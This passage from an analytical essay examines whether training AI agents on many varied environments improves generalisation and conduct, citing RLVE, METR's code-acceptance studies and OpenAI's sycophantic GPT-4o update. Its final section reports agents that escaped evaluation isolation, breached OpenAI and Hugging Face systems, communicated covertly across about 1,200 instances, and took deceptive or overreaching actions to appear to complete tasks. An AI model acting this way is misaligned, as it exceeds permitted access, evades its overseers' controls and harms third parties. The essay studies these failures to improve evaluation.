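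Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a model that had stopped improving on its original collection of about 136,000 problems. Its average score on six outside benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

Studies of agents that use tools found similar results. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with smaller improvements after the first 500. About half of that gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 percent. Because the comparison starts from zero environments, the gain also includes the effect of having any such training at all. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that scores improved as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and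 then to 85. It reports diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so a smaller gain was likely anyway.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four environments. The artificial problems led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered. But the two sets differed in the source of their problems as well as in the number of environments, so this result is weaker evidence that variety helps than the results from the nested collections in *RLVE*.

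All four studies measured skills such as reasoning, programming and tool use. They support the view that a varied suite teaches skills that carry over to new settings, but none tested whether it does the same for honesty or restraint. OpenAI's training on health tasks alone improved conduct in programming, which suggests that conduct can sometimes transfer without much variety of subject, provided the grader rewards it. Nobody has published a version of the *RLVE* experiment for conduct, which would vary the number of training environments and test on entire kinds of temptation left out of training.

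Zeng and colleagues also found that having a task in the suite isn't enough. They compared a fixed range of difficulty with one that rose as the model improved. The fixed range included every level the models reached, yet it consistently produced worse results because many of its problems were too easy or too hard for the models to learn from. The same applies to conduct. If the agent uses the stranger's password in every attempt at a job, there is no better attempt for training to reinforce. The company would first have to get the agent to ask occasionally, perhaps with an instruction or some worked examples.

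### Thousands of environments, or environments like the tests

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, expect scale to close much of the gap. They run Mechanize, which sells training environments. They compare reinforcement learning today with language models before GPT-3, when developers had to train a separate model for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, because it was larger and was trained on more text. They think training across thousands of varied environments will likewise produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

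By one estimate, spending as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining would require tasks that would take people about 10,000 years to complete. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about six years' worth. The proposed way to get that many tasks is to give a model a detailed specification of an existing program and ask it to write one that behaves identically. The grader only has to compare how the two programs behave.

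This method can supply a great many tasks, but it requires a reference program to copy, and no such program shows when an agent should leave a server alone. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take substantial work to write. They also doubt that this training would produce people's open-ended abilities, such as managing and planning in areas other than software.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more sceptical in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He tried to explain why models did so well on tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, might introduce a second one and then bring back the first. He said developers didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they used all of it. For reinforcement learning they do have to choose, and he thinks they inadvertently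 "take inspiration from the evals".

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first. Patel thought developers could either widen the suite until it includes good judgment about software, or find a way of training that lets a model learn judgment from one environment and use it in another. Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise much worse than people, and that adding environments would only work around it.

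His account of how laboratories choose environments rests on what he has heard. He and Mechanize also both have a stake in the question, since his company is looking for a different approach and Mechanize benefits from selling more environments. But if he is right, test scores could seriously overstate how well a model does across the broader objective. Suppose a developer cares about 100 kinds of situation, trains on 40 and tests 20. The model handles 90 percent of cases well in the kinds it trained on and 50 percent in the others, so its true average is 66 percent. If the developer chose the test independently of the training tasks, about eight of the 20 kinds would also be in training, and the test score would be about 66 percent. If the developer modelled the training tasks on the test, all 20 would be in training and the score would be 90 percent.

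Adding environments of this sort could therefore make a suite look more complete without improving the other 60 kinds. The *RLVE* results count against the strongest form of Sutskever's complaint, since models improved on environments they had never seen. However, the same team wrote all 400 environments to the same plan and chose 50 of them at random for testing. A new job for the coding agent may differ from its training much more than those puzzles differed from one another.

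### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests written for those issues 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's contributions by hand and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, only one had a fault in its main function, but all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that fixing a contribution that had passed would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

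A sample of four is very small. If half of all passing contributions were acceptable, four chosen at random would still all be unacceptable about 6 percent of the time. METR's larger 2026 study is better evidence. In that study, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing contributions. The changes were also much smaller, averaging about 17 lines of code compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

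The maintainers in METR's second study didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the average acceptance rate for model-written changes was 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

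METR's study can't show whether the gap is closing. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the field at release. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't score. Anthropic may have rewarded quality directly in training, so this improvement doesn't show that quality rises by itself as models pass more tests.

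Adding more bug-fixing tasks with the same kind of tests would not have caught most of the faults in the first study, because tests that run a program don't check its documentation. More thorough tests could have caught the contributions that failed to solve the problem or broke other code. To catch the remaining faults, a developer needs a different grader, such as a rubric for code quality. METR thinks the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier if language models can judge such work reliably.

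### An update that users liked

Both the training and the tests missed something in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its written guidelines discouraged such behaviour. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

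A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped. If 55 percent of users prefer the flattering version, a trial with 1,000 users would measure that preference with a standard error of about 1.6 points, and one with 100,000 users would reduce the error to about 0.16. OpenAI would only be more certain that users liked the update. A specific test for sycophancy probably would have caught the problem, and the company said afterwards that it was adding one.

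Adding a score may even have helped cause the problem. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If users' ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points. If their weight is 0.6, it trails by 0.2. A developer who adds a score therefore has to check whether it weakens the effect of existing scores on the model's behaviour.

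OpenAI also decided that qualitative concerns would block a launch even when its user trials looked good. This can help catch faults that nobody has written a test for, since a tester can notice something odd without being able to name it. But the policy would often block launches needlessly if testers' doubts are usually unfounded, and one case can't show how often they are.

### Agents that exceeded their task

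In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went well beyond what their tasks allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), which investigated the incident, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

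More cybersecurity tasks would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach if they scored only whether agents succeeded, and not whether they stayed within the permitted scope. But developers can find unscored behaviour in their records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had first appeared in May, and OpenAI blamed its agents' alignment as well as its own security. Responding better to this evidence could have done more than adding another task.

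A different sort of task might still have exposed the tendency earlier. In a separate progress report from June, METR (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. If difficulty brings out overreach, a suite that tests ability on hard tasks and restraint on easy ones will miss the problem, even though it includes both hard tasks and boundaries. Eight well-chosen tasks would include at least one hard task with a boundary in the way. They would not reveal agents communicating with one another if each test used a single agent, so the list of circumstances would also have to include the number of agents.

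The number of tasks matters for detecting rare behaviour. If an agent exceeds its scope in one job in 10,000, a test of 1,000 relevant jobs has about a 10 percent chance of showing it at least once, while a test of 100,000 would show it about ten times. This works only if the test checks the agent's conduct in every job and its jobs are as likely as real ones to lead the agent to exceed its scope.

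A developer could also turn an incident like this into a training task in which agents lose their reward for leaving the permitted network. Agents that then stayed inside it might have learned to respect limits in general, or only to stay inside that one. To find out, the developer would need to test them on a boundary not used in training, such as a colleague's mailbox or a customer's bank account.
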